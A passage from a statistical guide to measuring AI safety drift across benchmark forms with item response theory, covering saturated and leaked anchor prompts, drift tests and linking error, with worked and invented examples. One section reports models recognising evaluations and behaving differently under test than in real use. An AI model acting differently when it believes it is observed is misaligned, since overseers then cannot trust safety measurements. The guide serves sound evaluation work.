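On the spring form from the running example, the 20 hardest prompts provide 40% of the information about a snapshot at θ = 0.1, and the 40 easiest provide only 18%. The total information is 9.3, so one run has a standard error of about 0.33 logits. That is over three times the 0.1-logit fall the developer wants to detect.

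Prompts with high discrimination saturate faster than others. When a model's ability θ equals the prompt's difficulty, a prompt with a discrimination of 2 carries four times the information of a Rasch prompt. For a model three logits above the difficulty, it carries less than a quarter of the Rasch prompt's information, because the model already passes it 99.8% of the time.

### What a perfect score rules out

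Suppose a snapshot passes all 50 prompts in one category. A model that fails 6% of the time would pass 50 independent prompts in a row with probability 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. By the usual 95% standard, the perfect score therefore rules out a failure rate of 6%, but not one of 5.8%. The highest failure rate that a perfect score doesn't rule out is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 passes in a row.

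Two snapshots can both get perfect scores even though one fails ten times as often as the other. If their true failure rates are 0.2% and 2%, a difference of 2.3 logits, both will pass all 50 prompts about a third of the time.

### Why a saturated anchor can't carry a link

Suppose the autumn snapshot is 0.5 logits less safe than the spring one, and the developer gives both the same 400 anchor prompts. If the spring snapshot passes each anchor 99% of the time, the expected number of failures rises from 4 to 6.6, and chance alone typically moves that difference by about 3. If the spring snapshot passes each anchor half the time, expected failures rise from 200 to 249, and chance typically moves the difference by about 14. Only the harder anchors would show the decline clearly.

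With saturated anchors, the developer sees two nearly identical anchor scores and concludes that the snapshots are equally safe. It then attributes the whole fall from 90% to 86% to the harder form, so the correction for difficulty hides any real decline in safety.

A related problem is that calibration can't set a lower limit on the difficulty of an anchor that every model passes. If all 40 models in a panel pass, a difficulty of −8 explains the responses about as well as −5, so any finite estimate comes from the prior. With a Rasch model, a panel centred on 0 and a standard normal prior on difficulty, the estimate would be about −2.65. If a new panel of 40 also passes the anchor every time, the estimate is the same, and the anchor's difficulty seems not to have changed.

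Adding three saturated anchors, each with a difference of 0, to the earlier three-anchor example would lower B from 0.4 to 0.2 and hide half of the panel's real gain. It would also hide half of a real decline. Curve-matching methods reduce this error, but they can't supply information that the anchors lack.

A prompt's average pass rate can look acceptable even when no model passes it close to half the time. Wang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that eight of nine models always pass and one always fails, which has an average pass rate of 89%. When their filter for choosing anchors let in prompts with such all-or-nothing results, the calculated standard error of the worst prompt's difficulty rose above 100,000 logits, compared with a normal range of 0.15 to 1. They therefore keep a prompt only if at least one panel model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time.

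### How much a wide range of θ means

Item response theory can seem to separate models whose scores are all near the maximum. In the results of Spagliardi and colleagues, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, but their trait levels ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 could be nearly five units apart in trait level. The same happened on HarmBench, where 19 models scored 0.95 or more. On three other benchmarks, no model scored above 0.95.

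Some of this spread is real, since a score of 0.957 on 1,000 prompts is 43 failures and 0.999 is one, a gap far too large to be chance. But most of the stretching comes from the logit scale itself, because converting the two scores directly to logits, without any item model, puts them 3.8 units apart. Ranking by θ also gave almost the same order as ranking by raw score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

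The exact positions near the top depend on very few prompts and on the prior. Spagliardi and colleagues estimate θ with a standard normal prior, which amounts to solving

$$\hat\theta=\sum_j a_j\big(x_j-P_j(\hat\theta)\big)$$

where x is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. Without the prior, the left side would be 0. For a model that passes everything, every term on the right is positive, so no finite θ would satisfy the equation.

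A simplified case shows how much the prior matters. Take 1,000 Rasch prompts, all with a difficulty of −3:

| Failures out of 1,000 | θ, prior standard deviation 1 | θ, prior standard deviation 2 | θ, no prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 3.9 | infinite |
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 43 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The estimate for the model with 43 failures stays the same whatever the prior. The other two estimates move by half a logit or more, and the gap between them could be almost any size because it depends on a single response. When prompts differ in discrimination, a model's estimate also depends on which prompt it failed. Failing a prompt with a discrimination of 3 lowers the evidence for safety three times as much as failing one with a discrimination of 1, and the split-panel test by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that the highest discrimination estimates are the least trustworthy.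 A team could reasonably use such a scale to separate a model with a 95.7% pass rate from one with a 99.9% pass rate, but not to rank the five safest models or detect a small decline in one of them.

Part of the ceiling may come from the scoring. Spagliardi and colleagues counted a response as safe only if the judge gave it the top rating. They acknowledge that this discards information about severity. A model whose answers to the same 43 prompts went from mildly to seriously unsafe would keep the same score. An item model for graded responses could use the full range of ratings, but it can't help with prompts on which every answer gets the top rating.

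### Adaptive testing

If information peaks at a 50% pass rate, a tester should give each model prompts near its own level. Computerized adaptive testing does this one prompt at a time:

1. Start with a guess at the model's θ, such as 0.
2. Choose the unused prompt with the most information at that θ.
3. Score the response and re-estimate θ, which rises after a pass and falls after a failure.
4. Repeat until the prompts run out or the standard error is small enough.

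An adaptive test gives each model its own form and, when well run, pushes every model's pass rate towards 50%, so raw pass rates can't be used to compare models. The comparison depends entirely on the calibrated item properties.

Spagliardi and colleagues needed only six adaptively chosen prompts from the 5,694 in AIR-Bench 2024 to rank held-out models with a correlation of 0.91 to the full-benchmark ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that roughly ten adaptive items recover the scores of several safety benchmarks, which cuts the cost of running them by 97 to 99%. But random selection did as well as adaptive selection on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench. With about 3,000 of SafetyBench's 11,435 questions, adaptive selection reached 0.82 and random selection 0.97.

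Ranking ten different models is much easier than measuring drift in one. Even if all six prompts had a discrimination of 3 and matched the model's level exactly, the standard error of θ would be 0.27 logits. Adaptive selection also gives the same few prompts to many models, which makes the prompts more likely to leak.

Adaptive testing helps with saturation when the pool still has suitable items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated six capability benchmarks on 102 language models and then followed other models through training. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, one model's accuracy on 500 random questions levelled off in the last 30% of training. Its θ from 500 adaptively chosen questions kept rising, because the adaptive test had switched to harder questions on which the model was still improving.

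If the pool has no prompts near the model's level, the algorithm can only choose the closest ones available. Suppose a model is at θ = 5 and the hardest prompts in the pool have a difficulty of 1. It passes each of them 98% of the time, and 50 of them give a standard error of about 1.1 logits. Fifty prompts at its own level would give 0.28.

Hofmann and colleagues describe the same limit in calibration. Questions that no calibration model answered correctly all get practically the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than the whole panel soon reaches those questions, and the item model can't rank them by difficulty. They recommend updating the calibration regularly with newer models.

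### Adding harder prompts

The remaining option is to write new prompts whose difficulty matches the product's ability. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that error rates on its harder test set, Production Benchmarks, don't represent average production traffic. Harder prompts make a test more informative, but a model can fail 20% of them and very few of its users' actual requests, so a developer that wants to know both failure rates needs a separate test for each.

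Harder prompts also need difficulty values on the old scale. Wang and colleagues get these as needed from their fixed panel of nine models, in a method they call Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. Each of its four categories has its own Rasch scale: refusing harmful requests, over-refusal, following instructions with constraints, and resisting sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). For each category they generated 500 candidate prompts and kept between 183 and 416 as anchors.

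A new model first takes an adaptive test on the anchors. If its estimated θ falls outside the panel's range, a search program generates prompts by adding up to three complications to a plain request. It adds complications when the model passes too often and removes them when the model nearly always fails, until it has about 50 prompts that the model passes roughly half the time. The panel then calibrates the new prompts, and the program re-estimates the new model's θ with the old anchors fixed.

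The panel nearly always fails a prompt hard enough to match an unusually safe model, which makes the prompt's difficulty hard to estimate. In the refusal category, the panel models range from −0.76 to 1.05 logits, and the anchors placed one outside model, Falcon-H1R-7B, at 3.60. The Rasch model predicts that the strongest panel model would pass a prompt of that difficulty only 7% of the time, and that all 360 panel runs together would produce about ten passes. The chance error in the prompt's difficulty would be about 0.3 logits, three times the error for a prompt at the panel's own level. About a quarter of the information would come from the strongest model alone.

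The panel can therefore calibrate such prompts only roughly, and only if the Rasch curve still holds far from the panel's own level. Wang and colleagues report six cases in which an outside model fell beyond the panel's range and the search supplied new prompts. They dropped 13 of the 303 new prompts as saturated. The table compares estimates of θ from all the anchors with estimates from only the anchors the adaptive test used.

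| Model and category | Panel range | All anchors | All anchors + new prompts | Adaptive anchors | Adaptive anchors + new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, refusal | −0.76 to 1.05 | 3.60 | 3.28 | 4.91 | 3.12 |
| phi-4, refusal | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.19 | 2.26 | 2.76 | 2.80 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, refusal | −0.76 to 1.05 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 2.11 | 2.01 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, over-refusal | −1.27 to 0.81 | −2.20 | −2.22 | −1.81 | −2.34 |
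| Falcon-H1R-7B, instructions | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sycophancy | −2.44 to 2.18 | 3.13 | 2.96 | 1.78 | 2.35 |

The new prompts reduced the average difference between the two estimates for the same model from about 0.7 logits to about 0.3. But two of the six pairs still differ by more than half a logit, while the stated standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.05. Those standard errors assume the prompt difficulties are known exactly, so they leave out the error from the panel's calibration.

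Wang and colleagues found larger errors when they tested models within the panel. They ran the search on each of the nine panel models and checked whether the calibrated difficulties implied a pass rate near 50% for that model. The difficulties did so in most cases, but for a small DeepSeek model in the refusal category the predicted rate averaged 83%, so the scale placed the prompts well over a logit too low for that model. The fit included this model's own responses, a safeguard that a product far outside the panel would lack.

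An anchor's estimated difficulty can also depend on a single panel model. When Wang and colleagues removed one model at a time and recalibrated, the typical anchor moved by about 0.1 logits and no removed model's θ moved by more than 0.082. But in every category at least one anchor moved by more than 10 logits, probably because the removed model was the only one with mixed results on that prompt and the eight others always passed or always failed it. Such cases have little effect on an average over hundreds of anchors, but they might distort a link through 20.

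When a product has outgrown its panel, the most direct repair is to strengthen the panel. The developer can add one or two newer models while some anchors still challenge them, place them on the old scale through those anchors, and use them to calibrate the harder prompts. An earlier snapshot of the product is a natural candidate if the developer can keep it running unchanged and didn't use it to find the prompts. If it was used to find them, the next snapshot will look safer than it is. Once the new models pass every anchor almost every time, their positions on the old scale are as poorly determined as the product's.

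## When anchor items leak

A leaked anchor biases a link, unlike a saturated anchor, which only adds little information to it. Once a prompt enters a model's training data, the model passes it more often, and the developer is likely to mistake the higher pass rate for greater safety.

Anchors are also more likely to leak than other prompts because they must appear on at least two forms and so stay in use longest. *The Impact of Cheating on IRT Equating* (Jurich, 2011), a master's thesis about exams, points out that using many forms limits how many candidates see an ordinary item but exposes the anchor items more.

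A leaked anchor changes the conversion between forms, so it changes every score on the new form, including the scores of models that never saw the prompt. A leaked prompt that isn't an anchor does limited damage. If it becomes 1.2 logits easier, the score on a 100-prompt form rises by at most about 0.3 points.

Jurich simulated candidates cheating on leaked anchor items and tested five ways of putting two forms on one scale (mean-sigma, mean-mean, Haebara, Stocking-Lord and fixed anchor values). Cheating raised the equated scores of everyone who took the compromised form, and none of the five methods adequately corrected for it. The published version, *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating* (Jurich, DeMars and Goodman, 2012), reports the same inflation for the Stocking-Lord method.

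### How far a leak moves the link

Item parameter drift is a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination for test-takers at the same trait level. Suppose anchor j has a difficulty of b on the old scale, the correct link is B, and the anchor has since become δ logits easier. Leaving estimation error aside, the new calibration puts it at b − B − δ. Mean linking averages the differences between the old and new difficulties of n anchors:

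$$\hat B=\frac1n\sum_j\big[b_j-(b_j-B-\delta_j)\big]=B+\frac1n\sum_j\delta_j$$

The error in the link is therefore the average item parameter drift of the anchors. In the three-anchor example the correct link was 0.4. This is what happens if anchor 3 leaks and becomes 1.2 logits easier for the new panel:

| Anchor | Old calibration | New calibration, no leak | New calibration, anchor 3 leaked | Difference after the leak |
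|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| **Average** | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | **0.8** |

The spring snapshot in the running example had a θ of 0.2, which gave it 90% on the spring form. Suppose the autumn snapshot's true θ has fallen to −0.2 on the same scale, which would give it about 86% on that form. Its θ on the new scale is −0.6. Adding the correct link of 0.4 gives −0.2, but adding the incorrect link of 0.8 gives 0.2, so the developer reports 90% again and misses the drop.

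A single leak shifts B less when there are more anchors. One such leak among 20 anchors adds 0.06 logits to B, and two add 0.12, which is enough to hide the 0.1-logit fall in the running example. But anchors are usually stored together in one file or public dataset, so they may all leak at once. B is then too high by the full 1.2 logits, however many anchors there are.

The leak distorts mean-sigma linking even more. Anchor 3 was the hardest of the three, so the drop in its difficulty also narrows the spread of the new difficulties. The slope A is 1.89 instead of 1, and B is 1.51. A model at 1.0 on the new scale is then placed at 3.4 on the old one instead of 1.4.

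### Why a prompt gets easier

A safety prompt can become easier in at least four ways, and some of them reflect a real gain in safety.

The model may have memorised a leaked anchor item. Its training data may have included the prompt with a safe answer, or a web page that labels the prompt as a known jailbreak. The model then tends to do better on that exact wording, while a paraphrase stays about as hard as before.

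A developer can also train towards a known test without using its prompts. If the benchmark is known to hide requests for phishing emails inside short stories, the developer can write thousands of similar stories for training. Some of the resulting gain in score is real, because the product now handles such requests better. But if most of the anchors are stories and most of the form isn't, the link wrongly applies the gain to the whole form.

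World knowledge changes as well. A prompt about a new synthetic drug may fool a model trained before the drug was widely known, while a later model recognises the name and refuses. Exam boards have a similar problem when schools change what they teach.

Finally, a model may recognise the prompt as a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of the episodes in one pre-deployment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

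Recognizing that an item is a test may not by itself change a model's score. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents built on six models at OpenAI. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose also had the largest shortfall in tests compared with real use. The purpose of an old anchor in a familiar format is probably easier to guess, so recognition could make the anchor easier without any change in how the model treats users.

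In all four cases the anchor's difficulty has changed, so the developer should remove it from the link or reduce its influence. Knowing the cause helps the developer decide what else to check. If a model has memorised one prompt, other prompts from the same source are suspect, and if it recognises a format, every anchor in that format is suspect.

### Finding the anchors that moved

If a developer holds the anchors at their old values, they can compute a displacement for each one, which is roughly the distance between the fixed value and the value that would best fit the new responses. In the leak example, the fit would put the new panel's average at about 0.8. Anchor 3 would then look 0.8 logits easier than its old value, although the true change is 1.2, and the two sound anchors would look 0.4 logits harder.

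Displacements tend to balance out because the fit settles in the middle of the anchors. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* notes that analysts have reported about as many items getting harder as getting easier, even where they expected change in one direction. Part of that symmetry is an artefact of the statistic, so finding displacements on both sides of zero doesn't rule out a leak.

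There is no agreed threshold for when a displacement is too large. *How much item drift is too much?*, by O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues at two American medical boards, ends by asking readers which thresholds they use and why.

The robust z check replaces the average with the median, which one bad anchor barely affects. For an anchor whose old and new difficulties differ by d,

$$z=\frac{d-\text{median}(d)}{0.74\times\text{IQR}(d)}$$

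where IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the differences. The factor 0.74 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the differences follow a normal distribution.

Suppose ten anchors have differences of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.6. The median is 0.4 and the interquartile range is 0.2, so the last anchor has a robust z of 8.1, and the others are all between -1.4 and 1.4. The last anchor's ordinary z-score would be only 2.8, because its own value inflates the standard deviation. *Use of Robust z in Detecting Unstable Items* extends the method from the Rasch model to the two- and three-parameter models.

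The check also flags some stable anchors. ACT's *Finding Stability* (2022) cites simulations in which 8 to 13% of stable items failed the check, so a developer with 20 stable anchors should expect to lose about two. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (2021), on an adaptive test for American schools, flagged 4.2 to 6.9% of items, depending on the subject, and found that the scales remained stable. Those shares are below the false-alarm rates in the simulations, so chance could explain many of the flags, though the false-alarm rate also depends on the cutoff used to flag items.

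### Tests borrowed from the study of bias

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is easier for one group than for another at the same trait level. Exam boards check for it between groups such as boys and girls. A developer can use the same statistical tests to detect item parameter drift by treating the old and new panels as the two groups.

The Mantel-Haenszel test doesn't need an item response model. The developer sorts models into bands by total score and compares the two panels within each band. Here are invented results for one anchor, with 40 models in each panel:

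| Score band | Old panel: safe | Old panel: unsafe | New panel: safe | New panel: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 8 | 12 | 14 | 6 |
| Higher | 15 | 5 | 18 | 2 |

The test combines the bands into one odds ratio. Writing S and U for the safe and unsafe counts and N for the number of models in band k,

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_k S_k^{\text{new}}U_k^{\text{old}}/N_k}{\sum_k U_k^{\text{new}}S_k^{\text{old}}/N_k}=\frac{(14\times12+18\times5)/40}{(6\times8+2\times15)/40}=3.3$$

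The odds of passing this anchor are 3.3 times as high for a model in the new panel as for an equally high-scoring model in the old panel. The natural logarithm of 3.3 is 1.2, so the anchor is about 1.2 logits easier for the new panel. With a standard error of about 0.5 logits, even a leak this large is only just distinguishable from chance.

Panels of models are often too small to fill the bands. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used DIF methods on 61 model configurations (a model at one sampling setting) to find prompts that were harder in one language than in another. About 32% of their Mantel-Haenszel comparisons gave no result because bands were empty or nearly empty. The Mantel-Haenszel test also mainly detects items that are easier for one group by the same amount at every trait level. For the rest, the team relied on a logistic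 regression that predicts each response from total score, group and the interaction of the two.

For a likelihood-ratio test, the developer fits the item response model to both panels together twice, once with a single difficulty for the suspect anchor and once with a separate difficulty for each panel. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood. If the anchor's difficulty is the same for both panels, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In the two-parameter model, the developer also lets the anchor's discrimination differ between panels, and the cutoff rises to 5.99.

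This test needs other anchors to hold the scale in place while the suspect one varies, because the zero point of each group's scale is arbitrary (*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, 2024). An item can look easier only relative to other items that the analyst has decided to trust.

The distance between two prompts doesn't depend on the scale's zero point. In the leak example, anchors 1 and 3 were 2.0 logits apart in the old calibration and are 0.8 apart in the new one. The gap shrank by 1.2 logits, but the pair alone doesn't show whether anchor 3 got easier or anchor 1 got harder. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that work from such relative positions. It adds that even without a chosen set of anchors, some assumption is still needed to fix a common scale.

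### Linking without the bad anchors

Iterative purification removes suspect anchors and repeats the link until the rest agree. In the three-anchor example it works like this:

1. Link on all three anchors, which gives B = 0.8. The anchors differ from that by −0.4, −0.4 and 0.8.
2. Drop anchor 3, which is furthest from the link.
3. Link again on the other two, which gives B = 0.4. Both now agree exactly, so stop.

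Jewsbury and colleagues screened the Duolingo anchors in this way. They dropped a tenth of the remaining anchors in each round and stopped after at most five rounds, so their procedure keeps at least 59% of the anchors (0.9⁵). It therefore can't remove every leaked anchor if more than about 41% have leaked. It also discards some anchors when all of them are sound.

Stricter rules can leave no anchor items to link with. Zhang and colleagues excluded prompts that models nearly always passed or failed, then tried to narrow the rest down to a set that behaved the same way in all ten languages, but no prompts remained. A developer who insists that anchors stay perfectly stable through ten test refreshes could also end up with none.

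Dropping anchors can also unbalance the ones that remain. *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items* (Li, 2012) considered exams with mostly right-or-wrong questions and a few that earn partial credit. Removing some drifted partial-credit questions may leave an anchor set that no longer resembles the test. If the leaked safety anchors are all long manipulative conversations and dropping them leaves only blunt requests, the developer should add other long manipulative conversations whose difficulty has already been estimated on the old scale.

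Robust linking keeps all the anchors but gives outliers less influence. Mean linking finds the B that minimises the sum of squared gaps between B and the anchors' differences. Minimising the sum of absolute gaps instead gives the median, which in the leak example is the correct 0.4. ACT reports that He and Cui (2020) compared five methods and found that a least-absolute-values method estimated linking constants most accurately when item parameters had drifted. However, when errors are normally distributed and no anchors are bad, a median needs about 57% more anchors than a mean to be equally precise.

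### A test of anchor selection

Zhang and colleagues chose their 40 anchors from 315 prompts. For each prompt, they computed Lord's chi-squared, a measure of differential item functioning (DIF), between English and each of nine other languages, then kept the prompts with the lowest averages. They had to do this before they had a common scale, so they checked the method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts were sound.

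The simulation matched the real data in size, with 61 configurations, ten languages and ten answers to each prompt. It used the Rasch model, with the prompts' real difficulties and randomly drawn trait levels. It applied DIF to 10, 25, 40 or 50% of the prompts, in three patterns. In the balanced pattern, half of the affected prompts became 0.46 logits harder outside English and half became easier by the same amount. In the unbalanced pattern, all became 0.46 logits harder. In the realistic pattern, the changes came from the distribution estimated in the real data, with 59% harder and 41% easier. Each of the 12 combinations of share and pattern ran 300 times.

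The table gives the share of the 40 chosen anchors that were affected. It also gives the rank AUC, the probability that the statistic ranks an affected prompt as more suspect than a sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Pattern | Prompts affected | Bad anchors, random choice | Bad anchors, Zhang and colleagues' method | Rank AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10% | 10.2% | 0.4% | 0.941 |
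| Balanced | 50% | 49.8% | 4.2% | 0.941 |
| Realistic | 10% | 10.2% | 2.5% | 0.851 |
| Realistic | 50% | 49.7% | 27.0% | 0.797 |
| Unbalanced | 10% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 0.898 |
| Unbalanced | 25% | 24.3% | 8.1% | 0.741 |
| Unbalanced | 40% | 39.8% | 33.8% | 0.540 |
| Unbalanced | 50% | 50.2% | 60.4% | 0.374 |

The method did worse than choosing at random when half the prompts had become harder together. Zhang and colleagues call the realistic pattern a consistency check rather than independent validation, because they estimated its distribution using the same anchors.

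Leakage is closest to the unbalanced pattern, except that leaked prompts become easier instead of harder. By the formula for the error in B, a mean link through the chosen anchors would be off by about 0.04 logits if a quarter of the prompts were affected, 0.16 if 40% were, and 0.28 if half were. An error of 0.16 would be enough to hide the fall in the running example. These figures come from 610 answers per prompt in each language, which is more than many safety teams will have.

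### When most of the anchors move together

If two of the three anchors leak and each becomes 1.2 logits easier, the differences are 0.4, 1.6 and 1.6, and mean linking gives B = 1.2. The sound anchor is furthest from that value, so purification drops it. The remaining two both give 1.6, which is also the median of all three. If all three leak, every difference is 1.6 and no check detects a problem.

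The cause is the same identification problem as with the spring and autumn scores. The developer observes only d = B + δ for each anchor. Adding 1.2 to B and subtracting 1.2 from every δ leaves the data unchanged, so a panel that became safer by 1.6 logits produces the same results as one that gained 0.4 and had seen the anchors. Purification and robust linking rely on the assumption that most anchors are sound to separate these explanations. That assumption may be reasonable for exam questions, which tend to leak or go out of date a few at a time, but it is much less reasonable for a prompt file that a web crawler can collect all at once.

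Evidence from outside the anchor set can separate the two explanations. One source is a comparison with fresh prompts written to the same specification, using an archived snapshot whose training ended before the old anchors existed. The developer runs both the archived snapshot and the new one on both sets:

| | Old anchors | Fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Archived snapshot | 70% | 68% |
| New snapshot | 90% | 80% |
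| Gain in logits | 1.35 | 0.63 |

The new snapshot improved by about 0.7 logits more on the old anchors than on the fresh prompts. The two sets were about equally hard for the archived snapshot, so a difference in difficulty can't explain much of the extra improvement. The comparison of safety filters on public and newly written prompts had no such control.

This works even if every old anchor has leaked, but it takes many prompts. With 200 in each set, the excess has a chance error of nearly 0.4 logits, and with 800 it is just under 0.2. The developer also mustn't select fresh prompts on the basis that the archived snapshot failed them. If the new snapshot's training targeted the specification itself, the fresh prompts get easier too, and the comparison can't separate this effect from a general gain in safety.

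Sealed anchors are prompts that the developer calibrates at the start and then keeps out of routine use. The developer can calibrate them on open-weight models on its own machines, so no other company receives a copy. If the sealed anchors later give B = 0.4 and the regular ones give 1.6, the regular ones have probably leaked. The sealed set needs enough prompts to detect such a gap. Running it on a hosted model partly unseals it, because the provider then has the prompts.

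### Limiting exposure

Exam boards, including the one behind Sweden's university admissions test, try to slow leakage by controlling each item's exposure rate, the share of test-takers who see it. Adaptive tests would otherwise keep choosing the same highly informative items, so they often use a lottery. If an item would go to 80% of candidates and the limit is 20%, the program gives it to a random quarter of the candidates for whom it was chosen. The others get the next best item, which makes their scores slightly less precise.

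Questions can leak after a single sitting. Jurich recounts a case from Gregory Cizek's 1999 work on cheating, in which people on the American east coast took an exam to memorise its questions, then passed them to clients on the west coast who took the same test later that day. If those questions had been anchors, the west-coast group would have looked more able than it was.

When the test-takers are language models, the risk of an anchor item leaking depends more on who runs the models than on how many take the test. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own computer a hundred times without exposing the prompt to anyone, but a single run on a hosted model gives the provider a copy. If the provider trains on its logs, all of its later models may have seen the prompt. An evaluator can therefore protect an anchor better by limiting which providers receive it than by limiting how many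 times each model answers it.

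## How much uncertainty a link adds to a measured change

A link between two forms is an estimate even when no anchor has leaked. Each anchor gets slightly easier or harder between rounds, often for reasons nobody ever identifies, and a different set of anchors would have given a slightly different B. Linking error is the typical size of that difference. It belongs in the standard error of any change measured across two forms:

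$$SE_{\text{change}}=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2+LE^2}$$

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two snapshots' trait levels, each measured on its own form, and LE is the linking error. The formula adds the squares of these errors because independent errors partly cancel.

In the Rasch model with mean linking, linking error has a simple formula, which Robitzsch (2023), in *Linking Error in the 2PL Model*, derives as a special case:

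$$LE=\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The linking error is τ/√n, where n is the number of anchors and τ is the standard deviation of their shifts in difficulty after the link has removed their common shift. If τ is 0.3 logits and there are 20 anchors, the linking error is 0.3/√20, or about 0.07 logits.

### Why more trials don't help

Running an anchor prompt a thousand times measures the shift in its difficulty very precisely but doesn't make the shift smaller. Robitzsch derives the formula assuming infinitely many test-takers, and the linking error remains.

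In the running example, one run of the 100-prompt spring form gives a standard error of about 0.33 logits. The table assumes the same standard error for the autumn form and a linking error of 0.067.

| Runs of each form | Standard error of each θ | Standard error of the change, ignoring the link | Including the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
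| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The linking error hardly matters with one run, but with 100 runs it is the largest of the three errors. A developer who leaves it out will then think the 0.1-logit fall is more than two standard errors from zero when it is just over one. Even with unlimited runs, the fall would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

Only more anchors, or more stable ones, can reduce the uncertainty that the link adds. With shifts of 0.3 logits, even unlimited runs would leave a need for 35 anchors to make a measured fall of 0.1 logits statistically significant, and about 71 to detect a true fall of that size four times out of five.

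### Estimating the linking error

The developer can estimate τ as the standard deviation of the anchor differences. In the robust z example, nine of the ten anchors had differences between 0.2 and 0.6, and the other had a difference of 1.6. The standard deviation of all ten is 0.41, so the linking error is 0.13. Without the outlier, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the linking error is 0.05. Dropping a leaked anchor is right, but a developer who drops every anchor that differs from the rest will report a linking error that is too small.

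Most linking methods have no formula this simple. Robitzsch describes a general alternative, the jackknife, in which the analyst repeats the whole link n times, leaving out a different anchor each time:

$$LE=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{j}\big(\hat B_{(-j)}-\hat B\big)^2}$$

With the ten anchors, leaving out the outlier moves B from 0.50 to 0.38, and leaving out any other anchor moves it by at most about 0.03. The formula again gives 0.13. The jackknife also works for the slope A and for curve-matching methods, where each repeat takes very little computing time.

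The observed shifts also contain calibration error, because the developer only has estimates of each anchor's difficulty. Suppose the true shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each measured difference has a standard error of 0.26. The observed standard deviation will then be about 0.4, and dividing by √20 gives 0.09. This is a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty in B if no other term already counts the calibration error. More runs and a larger panel could reduce it only to about 0.07.

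Prompts that resemble each other make the linking error larger than the simple formula suggests. Several exam questions often refer to the same passage, and Robitzsch notes that such questions tend to shift together, so an analyst who treats them as separate will underestimate the linking error. The same problem arises with safety prompts when a developer writes five versions of one jailbreak template. If 20 anchors consist of four templates with five versions each, and all versions of a template shift by the same amount, there are only four independent shifts. The linking error is then 0.3/√4 = 0.15, more than double the estimate for 20 independent anchors.

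Changes in discrimination can add more. For the two-parameter model, when the first calibration sets the scale, Robitzsch gives the linking error of the new group's average μ as

$$LE(\mu)=\sqrt{\frac{\tau_b^2+(\mu-\bar b)^2\tau_a^2-2(\mu-\bar b)\tau_{ab}}{n}}$$

where τ_b is the spread of the shifts in difficulty, τ_a the spread of the shifts in the logarithm of discrimination, τ_ab the covariance between the two, and b̄ the anchors' average difficulty. If the anchors are as difficult as the group is able, the second and third terms vanish. If the group is two logits above the anchors, τ_b is 0.3, τ_a is 0.25 and the two kinds of shift are unrelated, the linking error for 20 anchors rises from 0.07 to 0.13. Old, easy safety prompts therefore make a link less certain in a second way, on top of carrying little information.

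### Several links in a row

Along a chain of forms, the squares of the linking errors add up. Four independent links of 0.067 each give

$$\sqrt{4\times0.067^2}=0.13$$

With unlimited runs, a fall would have to reach about 0.26 logits, or roughly two and a half percentage points on the spring form, to be statistically significant. The formula covers only shifts that scatter around zero. Leaked anchors nearly all get easier, so their errors add up directly along the chain, and no standard error accounts for them.

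The root-sum-of-squares formula also assumes that the linking error is independent of the other two errors. Jewsbury and colleagues point out that this is generally untrue, because the link comes from the same responses as the item properties, and that assuming it misstates the uncertainty of later comparisons. For example, if the anchors count towards the score, lucky answers on them raise the snapshot's θ and also change B. Linking each posterior draw separately, as they did for the Duolingo test, accounts for this dependence. A team without Bayesian software can account for much of it by resampling its models and anchors together and repeating the whole calculation each time, from calibration to final difference.

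Linking error affects only comparisons across forms. Two snapshots that take the same form on the same day share any linking error, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. Products tested after a refresh also share this error, so if five of them all seem to fall by 0.1 logits, those aren't five separate pieces of evidence, because a linking constant B that is 0.1 too low would produce all five falls.

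### PISA

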